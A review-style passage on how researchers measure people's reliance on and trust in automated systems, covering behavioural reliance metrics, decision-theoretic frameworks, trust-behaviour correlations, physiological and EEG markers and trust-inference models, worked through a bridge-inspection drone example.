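Scores also correspond only loosely to what people do with a system. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people worked with a robot through dialogue, then completed shortened and reworded versions of two established trust scales. One scale had an alpha of 0.95, which is near the top of the usual range. The researchers still cautioned that answers given afterwards may miss changes in trust during the collaboration, and they interpreted the scores alongside records of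 participants' behavior.

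## Experiments that record when people rely on a system

A researcher can record what the bridge supervisor does with the drone's list of cracks instead of asking her how much she trusts the drone. The researcher can do this at each joint without interrupting her, and can compare each decision with whether the drone was right. The easiest behaviour to count is how often people go along with a system, but researchers can learn very little from that count about whether people should have done so.

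### What researchers record

Experimenters measure reliance in several ways.

| Measure | What the researcher records | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Whether the person switches the system on, and for how long | Minutes the drone flies itself instead of by remote control |
| Agreement | How often the final answer matches the system's | Joints on which her report and the drone's list are the same |
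| Switching | How often the person drops a first answer for the system's | She marks a joint sound, sees "cracked" on the list and changes her mark |
| Weight of advice | How far a numerical estimate moves toward the system's | She revises her estimate of a crack's width |
| Checking | How often the person looks for evidence before accepting | She opens the close-up photograph |
| Takeover | Whether, and how quickly, the person overrides the system | She takes the controls as the drone nears a cable |

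The weight of advice is (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate). If the supervisor first estimates a crack at 2 mm, the drone reports 3 mm and she settles on 2.4 mm, the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the drone's estimate, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. If the drone's estimate equals her first one, the formula divides by zero and the researcher has to discard the case.

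*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, distinguishes delegation, in which the operator switches the automation on unprompted, from compliance, in which the operator does so after a prompt. Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" differently. Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), defines it as agreeing with a system when it raises an alert. The counterpart, "reliance" in a narrow sense, means agreeing with the system when it gives no alert.

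A system's false alarms and misses affect these two behaviours differently. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a decision aid in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. They complied more with an aid prone to misses than with one prone to false alarms, but they relied more, in the narrow sense, on the aid prone to false alarms. This is sensible because when an aid often misses obstacles, its silence is poor evidence of a clear path, but its alarms are usually genuine. A researcher who combined both behaviours into one score might find no difference between the aids.

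Agreement is particularly easy to misread, because people and systems often reach the same answer independently. If the supervisor and the drone both classify a joint as sound, she may not have relied on the drone. Researchers usually address this with a judge-advisor design, in which participants answer alone, see the system's answer and then give a final answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes two ways to score the results. Schemmer and colleagues' "Appropriateness of Reliance" framework measures how often people abandon a wrong first answer for the AI's correct one, and how often they keep a right first answer when the AI is wrong. The "Technology Dominance" framework uses odds ratios to measure how strongly the AI's advice influences people toward better or worse answers.

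The two frameworks use different terms for the same behavior. Replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in Schemmer's framework, "beneficial over-reliance" in Technology Dominance, and "appropriate reliance" in the older scheme that ignores first answers. A finding that an explanation increased over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scheme the researchers used, since in Technology Dominance the increase could be beneficial.

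### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

Accepting an output helps only if the output is right, so two rates matter: the share of correct outputs that people accept and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Suppose the drone labels 100 joints, 80 of them correctly, and two users each review all 100 labels. Because every joint is either cracked or sound, rejecting a wrong label gives the right answer, and rejecting a correct label gives a wrong one.

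| | User A | User B | Blind reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, of 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 14 | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 6 (30%) | 16 (80%) | 0 (0%) |
| All outputs accepted, of 100 | 86 | 64 | 100 |
| Correct final answers | 78 | 76 | 80 |

User A accepts 86 labels, which could give her anywhere from 66 to 94 correct answers. She would get 94 by accepting all 80 right labels and 6 wrong ones, and 66 by accepting all 20 wrong labels and 66 right ones. She actually gets 78 and User B gets 76, both fewer than the 80 they would have got by accepting every label.

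This ranking assumes that all mistakes are equally serious. Suppose instead that accepting a wrong label is five times as serious as rejecting a right one, perhaps because an engineer later reviews every joint on which a user overruled the drone. If rejecting a right label adds 1 penalty point, A's 8 wrongful rejections and 14 wrongful acceptances add up to 8 + 70 = 78 points. B's mistakes add up to 20 + 20 = 40, and blind reliance gets 100. B now does much better than A, who does barely better than someone who rejects every label and gets 80.

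More generally, let accepting a wrong label carry a loss of k units. The total loss is then 8 + 14k for A, 20 + 4k for B and 20k for blind reliance. Blind reliance has the smallest loss of the three when k is below 1.25, and B has the smallest when k is above 1.25. A never has the smallest loss, although A gives more correct answers than B. When k is above 15, even B would do better to reject every label.

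A rate of reliance cannot be judged good or bad until someone has stated how much harm comes from relying on the system when it is wrong and from not relying on it when it is right. If a new screen design raises acceptance from 64 to 86 per cent, its designers cannot tell from that increase alone whether the design is better.

### Relying too often and relying in the wrong places

Another weakness of the two rates is that they measure decisions by their outcomes. If the drone labels 95 per cent of sunlit joints correctly and nothing distinguishes the other 5 per cent, the supervisor should accept its label on all of them. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, she still over-relies whenever a label is wrong.

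*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition also leads to contradictions. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to rely on it too little. Yet most of that person's mistakes may come from accepting wrong outputs, which looks like relying on it too much. User A, for example, would have done better by accepting every output, but 14 of her 22 mistakes came from accepting wrong ones.

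Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case. The *reliance level* is the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two answers differ. Over-reliance means a higher reliance level than the rational decision-maker's, and under-reliance a lower one. The framework then uses four scores:

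- R₀, the baseline, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the person.
- R, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's score.
- B is the score that people actually achieve.
- Rₘ is the best score possible at the reliance level that people actually chose.

From these scores they calculate two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

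Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are fractions of the maximum gain a person and an AI could get by combining their answers.

Suppose the supervisor and the drone disagree about 40 joints, 20 in sunlight and 20 in shade. The drone is right about 18 of the sunlit joints and 6 of the shaded ones, and the supervisor is right about the rest. She would get 24 answers right by always siding with the drone and 16 by always siding with herself, so R₀ is 24. A rational decision-maker would side with the drone in sunlight and with the supervisor in shade, which gives 18 + 14 = 32 correct answers and a reliance level of 50 per cent.

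The supervisor hasn't noticed that light matters. She sides with the drone on three-quarters of the joints in each group, chosen more or less at random, and gets 22 right on average. Someone who sided with the drone equally often but chose well would get 28 right by accepting all the sunlit labels and half the shaded ones. Her reliance loss is (32 − 28)/8 = 0.5 and her discrimination loss is (28 − 22)/8 = 0.75. The two losses add up to more than 1 because she does worse than the baseline.

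By this measure she over-relies, so her employer might tell her to trust the drone less. If she then sided with it on half the joints, still ignoring the light, her reliance level would be perfect but her expected score would fall from 22 to 20. She needs to know instead that the drone does badly in shade.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo's team found that people did follow the AI more often than they should have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in the AI would have addressed the smaller problem.

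In another reanalysis, Guo and colleagues examined an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing by consulting their judgments. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing that people and the AI do better together than the AI alone, whatever the participants did.

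In another experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants made a prediction before they saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction with the question. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. From the same experiment, Guo and colleagues calculate a lower reliance loss for people who predicted first, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer helps researchers identify reliance, but it can also change how people rely on the AI.

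The method requires people's independent answers and assumes that their final answer is either their own or the AI's, so it doesn't fit estimates that can fall in between. The benchmark is also hard to calculate when every case is different. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treat the observed outcome of each case as if the rational decision-maker could have predicted it, which is close to hindsight and sets the benchmark too high. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases to avoid this problem.

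### What participants need to know

Researchers also cannot expect participants to make the best decision without the information they need. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers may call decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational participant could have identified the best ones. Participants must know their options, the possible outcomes and how the researchers will score their answers, and have enough information to judge how likely each outcome is.

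Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined experiment on booking flights, in which participants know how accurate a model is but not how often flights are late. The same gap would undermine an experiment with the drone. Suppose it labels 80 per cent of cracked joints and 80 per cent of sound joints correctly. If half of all joints are cracked, the label "cracked" is right 80 per cent of the time. If only one joint in ten is cracked, the label is right just 31 per cent of the time, because out of every 100 joints the drone correctly flags 8 cracked ones and wrongly flags 18 sound ones. A participant who knows only the accuracy figure cannot tell how far to trust the label. If she accepts a wrong label, her mistake is not evidence of bias.

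Experiments often don't give participants enough information to identify the best decision. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021, and judged that their standard for providing this information applied to 39. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 provided the information in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. The published descriptions of another 4 weren't detailed enough to tell.

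Only 7 of the 39 studies paid participants by the same scoring rule used to judge them, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee. In the example of the 100 joints, user A might try to get as many answers right as possible while the researcher weights errors five to one. The researcher would then call her careless, although she did quite well at the task as she understood it.

One objection is that real supervisors seldom receive a table of payoffs, so an experiment that provides one may no longer resemble their work. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers can still study decisions without well-defined problems, but should then describe what people do without calling it biased. They also accept that random assignment can show that one design produces more accurate answers than another. Their criticism therefore weakens claims such as "people over-rely on AI" more than it weakens comparisons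 between two designs. The studies they examined are at least five years old, and practice may have improved since.

### How closely trust scores match behaviour

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both how much people said they trusted a system and how much they relied on it. The correlation across people was "quite low", which suggests that reliance is not a direct measure of trust, although some researchers treat it as one.

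Patton's dissertation includes a review of the same question. Across 25 correlations from individual studies, the correlation between trust scores and behaviour averaged 0.15 and ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Squaring the average shows that trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, a person with above-average trust has about a 55 per cent chance of above-average reliance, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

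The highest correlation, 0.71, came from an experiment with six people. The studies with 100 or more participants produced correlations between −0.06 and 0.44. One paper reported a significant correlation for one kind of behaviour but gave no figure for a non-significant one, so the average may be slightly too high.

The measured correlation may also understate the relationship between trust and reliance. Participants in one condition usually work with the same system under the same circumstances, so their trust varies little, which weakens the correlation. They also interpret rating scales differently, so one person's 5 may express the same attitude as another's 6. These problems make the correlation a poor estimate of how strongly trust influences reliance. They don't justify using one as a substitute for the other, because a researcher who does so has the same imperfect measurements.

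Trust ratings and reliance do tend to move together when the system changes. Patton and Wickens found that greater reliability raised both, although trust ratings rose twice as fast. A company that improves its drone should therefore expect a larger change in its questionnaire results than in its supervisors' behaviour. It also cannot assume that the supervisors who trust the drone most also use it most.

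Ranes and colleagues tested the connection with 17 active-duty military aviators, who had an average of about 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four simulator trials of about five minutes, in which they had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources at the same time. The aviators could switch on automation for any of these four tasks. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two. The aviators answered questions about their general readiness to trust automation before the trials, and completed the scale developed by Jian and colleagues after each one.

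Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general gave higher trust scores after the trials. But neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves, or whether they followed a prompt to do so. Their use of automation depended much more on the task. They delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They followed prompts more often when their workload was high.

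These results fit the low correlations in Patton's review, but 17 people are too few to establish that no relationship exists. At that sample size, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed one of 0.15 or even 0.30. Ranes and colleagues also analysed Jian's scale as a single total, which may have hidden separate effects of trust and distrust.

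The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels of reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels good enough, which is plausible, since scores rose when the automation was on for longer. Still, the amount of use was a poor guide to how reliable the automation was, so in Lee and See's terms the aviators' behaviour had low resolution.

Reliance on one machine can also depend on the others around it. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research on the "pull-down effect", in which trust in one part of a system affects trust in the whole. If one of the bridge company's three drones performs badly, the supervisor may begin to doubt the other two. The article also reports that experienced pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, so the effect isn't inevitable. An experiment needs several drones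 to detect the effect, and it should record reliance on each one separately.

### Why people's behaviour departs from their trust

People often choose between using a system and doing the work themselves. Suppose one supervisor expects the drone to judge 80 per cent of joints correctly and herself 90 per cent, while another expects 60 per cent from the drone and 40 per cent from himself. The second has more reason to use the drone, even though the first trusts it more. Trust minus self-confidence should therefore predict use better than trust alone.

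Patton tested this idea in three experiments. In one, participants managed a simulated warehouse, and the more their trust exceeded their self-confidence, the more they used the automation. The same relationship appeared in a second experiment, where participants had to detect hostile ships. In the third, with the same task, changes in the gap between trust and self-confidence again influenced use. However, self-confidence can be a poor guide to skill. Patton cites work from 1995 in which people's accuracy without automation was not correlated with how much they used it. A person may reject good help because they overestimate their own ability, even though they think well of the system.

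A heavy workload also gives people a reason to rely on a system they don't particularly trust. An operator handling four tasks at once may hand one over because they would otherwise neglect it. In Ranes's experiment, workload ratings averaged 20.8 when aviators followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Patton's ship experiments had similar results. Participants' use of automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels, and how hard they found the work also influenced use.

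The evidence on workload is mixed. Of three earlier studies that Patton compares, one found that heavier workload increased trust and compliance, but that reliance in the narrow sense was highest when workload was light. Another found no effect on trust or reliance. Part of the difficulty is that making a task harder doesn't always make people feel busier. In the warehouse experiment, a harder version of the task changed neither automation use nor self-confidence.

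Whether people rely on a system also depends on how long it takes to check its output. A supervisor who doubts a label will probably open a close-up photograph if that takes five seconds. If the only way to check is to send a climber for half an hour, she may accept the label despite having the same doubts. A researcher who recorded only acceptance would conclude that she trusts the drone more in the second case.

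For the same reason, checking is an ambiguous sign of distrust. In one experiment in Patton's review, participants could ask for more information before they accepted or rejected a system's suggestion. Those who trusted the system more tended to ask for more information (a correlation of 0.35 among 45 people). Patton distinguishes this result from studies of where people look, because requesting and absorbing new information takes more effort than a glance. People who open the photograph may be suspicious of the drone, or they may be thorough and value the information it provides.

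These explanations suggest that researchers who record reliance should also record self-confidence, workload and the time needed to check an output.

### What laboratory stakes leave untested

Participants in most reliance experiments risk very little. A wrong answer may cost them a few cents, or nothing if they receive a flat fee, so the risk that Jacovi and Miller consider essential to trust is often missing.

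Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tried to create more serious stakes in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. A robot first guided each participant to a room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed toward an exit at the back of the building, away from the door participants had used to enter. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had just guided badly. In small follow-up studies, the robot pointed toward a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

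This is striking evidence that people under pressure may follow a machine despite its poor record, but weaker evidence about why. Participants knew they were in a study and may have assumed that the researchers would not lead them into danger. They may also have thought that a robot waiting in a smoky corridor was there for emergencies and knew a better route. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so the researchers could not compare people who followed it with people who refused. Each person also made only one decision, which cannot show whether they would have distinguished good directions from bad.

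Most laboratory systems also fail far more often than people would accept in daily use. Researchers need errors in order to measure how people respond to them, so they study systems that are right 70 or 90 per cent of the time. An experiment with 200 participants who make 20 decisions each produces 4,000 decisions. A system that fails once in 10,000 decisions would probably not fail in that experiment, so the researchers could not measure whether people notice its failures. Yet someone who has seen thousands of correct outputs has good reason to stop checking. Studies of systems in long-term use are needed to find out whether that person would still catch the next error.

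## Physiological signals and eye movements as signs of trust

The bridge supervisor's actions reveal little about her trust in the drone between decisions, but sensors can record her eye movements and signals from her skin and brain without stopping her work. Researchers hope to use these signals to follow trust from moment to moment. A questionnaire interrupts the task and, as Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, makes people self-conscious about their trust. Engineers are also interested in these signals because a machine could adjust its behaviour to its user's trust only if it could sense that trust. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) set out to build such a sensor in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*.

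No sensor records trust itself. Each records something physical, from which the researcher infers trust through a chain of assumptions.

| Method | What the equipment records | Assumed link to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Where a person looks, how often and for how long | People check a system less when they trust it |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweat | People are tenser and more alert when they distrust a system, so they sweat more |
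| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Voltages at the scalp produced by brain activity | A trusted system's errors are more surprising, and a distrusted system takes more effort to monitor |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, measured with light | Worry and close monitoring make parts of the cortex more active, which changes their blood oxygen |

### Eye movements

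Eye movements are the most direct of these signs of trust, because looking at a system is a way of checking it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023), a NASA conference paper, combined three experiments in which automation handled a monitoring task. People who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Trust based on its process or purpose showed no such relationship. This makes sense, since a glance at a drone's video can show whether it is photographing the right joint but not why its designers built it. However, the team formed its hypothesis from its own earlier work, so independent experiments would be a stronger test.

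Studies of cars have found similar results. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they monitored the automation. Stites and colleagues describe an automated parking experiment in which people spent more time watching a system they trusted less.

People also look away from a system for reasons other than trust. Suppose a supervisor glances at a drone's display 20 times in a quiet ten minutes, and 8 times in the next ten because she is also directing traffic. Her trust may not have changed. She may also look more often when the drone flies near a cable, because a mistake there would be more serious.

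### Skin conductance and heart rate

Researchers measure skin conductance with two electrodes attached to a person's fingers. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, controls sweating, so people cannot easily fake the signal. Software separates the signal's slowly changing level from the brief peaks that follow events. According to Li and colleagues, researchers usually take lower conductance as a sign of lower mental load and less emotional arousal, and associate it with greater trust.

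Mental load and arousal can fall for reasons unrelated to trust. Akash and colleagues cite a study of text chat in which trust and mental load both affected average skin conductance, so a change in the signal could have come from either. Skin conductance also responds to heat and movement, so in their own experiment Akash and colleagues kept the room at about 22 to 23 °C and asked participants to hold their hands still on a desk. A supervisor flying a drone in hot weather cannot control the temperature or keep their hands still.

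Stites and colleagues describe an experiment with a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures, questionnaires and behaviour largely did not agree. They suggest that heart rate may reflect stress or workload more than trust. The measures also covered different periods, since the heart data came from the 20 seconds after an incident.

### Brain responses to a machine's errors

An EEG cap records voltages many times a second, but the response to a single event is hard to see among the brain's other activity. Researchers therefore average the recordings that follow many similar events to get an event-related potential. If people expect a trusted system to be right, its errors should surprise them and produce a larger response.

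Stites and colleagues tested this idea with 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories, a US research centre. They adapted a flanker-task experiment from *Learning From the Slips of Others* (de Visser, Beatty and colleagues, 2018). In a flanker task, people identify the middle letter of a row such as HHSHH while ignoring the letters on either side. Participants did the task themselves, then watched what they believed was a machine-learning algorithm do it. While watching, they saw only the middle letter, followed by the algorithm's answer.

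Each participant watched four blocks of 160 answers. The algorithm was right 60 per cent of the time in two blocks and 90 per cent in the other two. At each level of reliability, it handled both letters equally well in one block and favoured one letter in the other. Participants rated their trust after each block.

| Time after the algorithm's answer | Did errors produce a different response from right answers? | Did reliability change the response to errors? |
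|---|---|---|
| 125–175 milliseconds | No | No |
| 200–250 milliseconds | Yes | No |
| 500–700 milliseconds | Yes | Yes, it was larger for the 90 per cent algorithm |

The late response could reflect either trust or the rarity of errors. Participants also gave the 90 per cent algorithm higher trust ratings, but that algorithm made only 16 errors in a block, compared with 64 for the other. Stites and colleagues note that the late response resembles a well-known brain response to rare events, which people produce whether or not trust is involved. If an inaccurate drone labelled nearly every joint "cracked", a rare "sound" label might surprise the supervisor even though she trusted neither label.

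The relationship between trust and the size of the response also changes direction. The late response was larger for the more trusted algorithm. But among people watching the same algorithm, the only significant correlation was negative (−0.49), so people with larger responses reported less trust. De Visser's team had found a positive correlation between trust and an earlier response. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a large response whether trust is high or low.

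That negative correlation may be due to chance. Stites and colleagues calculated twelve correlations, for three responses in each of four blocks. They reported a p-value of 0.032 for this one after correcting for multiple comparisons, but their figures imply that they corrected for only two. Correcting for the four blocks would give about 0.064, and correcting for all twelve correlations would give about 0.19. Neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

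When the 60 per cent algorithm favoured one letter, it was right 80 per cent of the time on that letter and 40 per cent on the other. Participants trusted it more on the favoured letter, but their EEG responses to its errors did not differ between the two, so the ratings were more informative in this respect. Telling half of the participants about the bias in advance changed neither the EEG responses nor the ratings. Participants had nothing to lose and did not use the algorithm's answers to make decisions, so the experiment measured their detection of errors more directly than their trust.

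### Brain rhythms and blood oxygen

EEG researchers also measure the strength of brain rhythms in different frequency bands. Theta activity, at 4 to 8 cycles per second, is a common candidate for measuring trust. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data*, Cheung, Shih and colleagues (2025) recorded theta activity in 30 people who used three music recommenders. The recommenders correctly predicted whether the person would like the next song 80, 50 and 20 per cent of the time.

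Trust ratings fell in that order. Theta activity was lowest for the 80 per cent recommender but did not differ significantly between the other two, so a device that relied on theta would have missed the difference in trust between them. Pupil size depended on the combination of accuracy, the prediction and whether the person liked the song, so it seems closer to a measure of surprise than of trust.

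The 20 per cent recommender also shows that expectation differs from trust. Participants could anticipate it better than the recommender that was right half the time, yet they trusted it less. Because it was wrong four times in five, its predictions were informative to anyone who assumed the opposite. Participants seem to have done this without being told, since in a learning model fitted to the experiment they came to expect more enjoyment after a prediction of "dislike".

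An fNIRS headset shines near-infrared light through the scalp and measures how much returns, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* reports that the signal followed perceived risk as traffic became more complex. Perceived risk was higher toward the end of the drive, but trust scores rose afterwards. The researchers suggest that their questionnaire measured a general readiness to trust, which grew as people became used to the car. A rise in blood oxygen may therefore mean that the road looks dangerous to a person, even if their trust in the car is stable or growing.

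Researchers have little evidence about where in the brain to look for trust in machines. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a review, found only eleven studies that manipulated trust in automation, measured brain activity and reported the locations involved.

### Classifiers that infer trust

No single signal identifies trust, so many researchers combine several with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. In *PPTP*, Guo, Fan and colleagues (2025) recorded heart activity, skin conductance and muscle activity from 30 people who took turns with an autonomous system to stack blocks, steering a robotic arm to place their own. Participants answered a trust questionnaire after each block, and the researchers used the answers to label trust as low, medium or high.

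The classifier chose the right label 78.5 per cent of the time from the bodily signals alone, and 81.1 per cent when it also had data on how stable the stack was. The paper does not report how common each of the three labels was, so it is unclear how much better this is than guessing. If the labels were equally common, guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, but if 65 per cent of them were "high", always answering "high" would be right 65 per cent of the time. The paper also does not report whether the classifier was tested on people whose data it had not learned from.

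A bigger problem is that trust and workload scores rose together, from lowest in the easy task to highest in the hard one. Participants could see the blocks directly in the easy task, relied on cameras in the medium task, and worked from inverted camera images in the hard task. People who struggled to place their own blocks may have thought better of the autonomous system.

Suppose 75 per cent of the trust labels in the easy task were "low", 75 per cent in the medium task were "medium" and 75 per cent in the hard task were "high". A device that perfectly detected workload alone would predict trust with 75 per cent accuracy. To rule out the possibility that a classifier is only detecting workload, researchers would have to show that it can distinguish levels of trust within a single task.

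Labels can also come from the experiment's design. In 2018, Akash and colleagues recorded EEG and skin conductance from 45 people who judged reports from a simulated obstacle sensor. They labelled the data "trust" when the sensor was always right and "distrust" when it was right half the time, whatever the participants felt. Classification accuracy averaged about 71 per cent using the same signal features for everyone and 79 per cent using features chosen for each person. The published error rates imply that roughly 55 to 60 per cent of the data was labelled "distrust", so always guessing "distrust" would have been right about that often.

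Those accuracies are probably too high. The researchers cut the recordings into one-second segments that overlapped by half, then divided them at random between training and testing, so a test segment could share half its data with a training segment. Each person also saw the reliable sensor in one block of trials and the faulty sensor in another, so tiredness or a gradual change in the electrodes could have helped the classifier distinguish the blocks.

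Accuracy can also make a weak result look strong when one label is more common than the other. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction (2025)* used face images and skin conductance to predict trust in health recommendations. In the later of its two time windows, accuracy was 75 per cent. But given one trusting and one non-trusting case, the classifier would identify the trusting one only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the earlier window, it would do so 87 per cent of the time.

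### What questionnaire labels pass on

A classifier trained on questionnaire answers learns to predict those answers, including any errors caused by biased wording or careless replies. Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.7 with people's actual trust, and a classifier's output correlates at 0.8 with the questionnaire. The classifier's correlation with trust could then be anything from 0.13 to 0.99. It would be near the top if the classifier captured the part of the answers that reflects trust, and near the bottom if it mostly captured the rest.

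Frequent ratings reduce one of these faults, which is that people forget how their trust changed. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their trust on a slider every 30 seconds as they checked an autonomous system's analysis of satellite data. Everyone received the same definition of trust, and their pay depended on their decisions.

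The model treats trust as a hidden quantity that changes over time, and estimates it from earlier estimates and the current EEG. It matched the slider ratings better than two other models, a simpler one that also followed trust over time and one that treated each moment separately. Because trust often changes slowly, some of this success may come from carrying earlier estimates forward. Comparing the model with one that received no EEG would show how much the brain signal adds. The training data also came from interrupting people twice a minute, although the EEG is meant to make such interruptions unnecessary.

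### Separating trust from workload, stress and surprise

According to Walker and colleagues, construct validity is the main criterion for any measure of trust, including EEG, skin conductance and fNIRS. To establish it, an experiment would have to vary trust independently of other influences on the signal, such as workload. Participants could use a reliable and an unreliable drone, each with an easy and a hard second task. Suppose the unreliable drone raises a skin-conductance score by 2 points and the hard task raises it by 4. Participants using the reliable drone with the hard task would then score higher than those using the unreliable drone with the easy task. The score would be sensitive to trust, but researchers could not infer trust from it without knowing the workload.

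In most experiments, the rare outputs are the wrong ones, so a response to an error may be a response to surprise. Stites and colleagues suggest studying outputs that are unexpected but right. If these produce the same response as unexpected errors, the response is a sign of surprise. Researchers could also vary the danger while keeping the system's reliability the same, to find out how much of the signal comes from stress.

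A supervisor who distrusts a drone checks it more, and checking adds to workload. A statistical correction that subtracts all effects of workload would therefore remove some of the evidence of distrust. This problem doesn't arise with workload from other sources, such as a radio call or a confusing screen, which an experiment can vary separately.

Researchers should test a classifier on people and tasks that were absent from its training data, and report its accuracy beside that of always guessing the most common label. Its trust estimates should predict what people do next, such as whether they open a photograph, better than workload alone does.

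### Where the signals are useful now

Eye tracking is most useful when the task itself requires a person to watch something. Many cars can steer and control their speed but still need constant supervision from the driver. Not watching the road is dangerous whether the cause is trust, boredom or a phone, so the car can warn the driver without estimating trust.

EEG is useful in the laboratory for studying which errors people notice and which they expect. Stites and colleagues also propose using brain responses to develop better questionnaires, which would work without EEG equipment. However, EEG is awkward to use. In their experiment, blinks, movement and other interference made an average of 21.5 per cent of trials unusable, and up to 77 per cent for some participants.

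The case for letting a machine act on its own estimate of someone's trust is much weaker. When Akash and colleagues tested their common set of features on 12 more people, the classifiers correctly identified 79 per cent of the "distrust" segments and 65 per cent of the "trust" segments. If a drone used a classifier with these error rates, and its supervisor distrusted it in 10 of every 100 segments, the classifier would flag about 8 of those 10 but also about 31 of the other 90, so only about one warning in five would be correct.

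Akash and colleagues argue that mistaking trust for distrust would do little harm, since the machine's goal would be to increase trust. But if the supervisor already trusts the drone as much as she should, its attempts to reassure her could lead her to over-trust it.

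## Models that estimate trust during use and correct it

A machine can estimate how much its user trusts it from its own record of successes and failures and from what the user does, without electrodes or an eye tracker. It has to keep updating the estimate because each success or failure can change the user's trust, and a single questionnaire would miss those changes. With an up-to-date estimate, the drone's software could warn the bridge supervisor when she seems to trust the drone too much.

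People adjust their expectations of an AI with experience. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants made repeated decisions with an AI that stated its confidence. At first they expected the AI to be right about 65 per cent of the time when it stated 50 per cent confidence. With practice, their expectations came close to the AI's actual accuracy, even when it overstated or understated its confidence. The researchers inferred these expectations using a model of participants' choices, which matched 75 per cent of decisions, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

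### What goes into a model

The oldest models are time series, which calculate trust from its previous value and from what has just happened. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe an early example by Lee and Moray. People ran a simulated orange juice plant and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. The model is

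T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

where T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F is the occurrence of a fault and a is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the φ terms set how much the previous trial still matters. If φ₁ is 0.8 and nothing else changes, a 2-point drop in trust shrinks to 1.6 points after one trial and to about 0.2 after ten.

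A later time-series model by Gao and Lee tracks self-confidence the same way it tracks trust. It uses the difference between the two to predict whether people will use automation. This difference also influenced use in Patton's experiments.

Bayesian models start with an initial estimate of the person's trust and revise it as evidence arrives. Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo, for example, combines a robot's performance with the person's interventions and occasional reports of trust. It outputs a probability for each possible level of trust, which also shows how uncertain the estimate is.

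A machine can also use a decision model to choose what to do next. These models, called partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), treat trust as a hidden state, which the machine cannot observe but can infer from behaviour. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), for instance, presents a model that infers trust from a robot's performance and from whether the person takes over.

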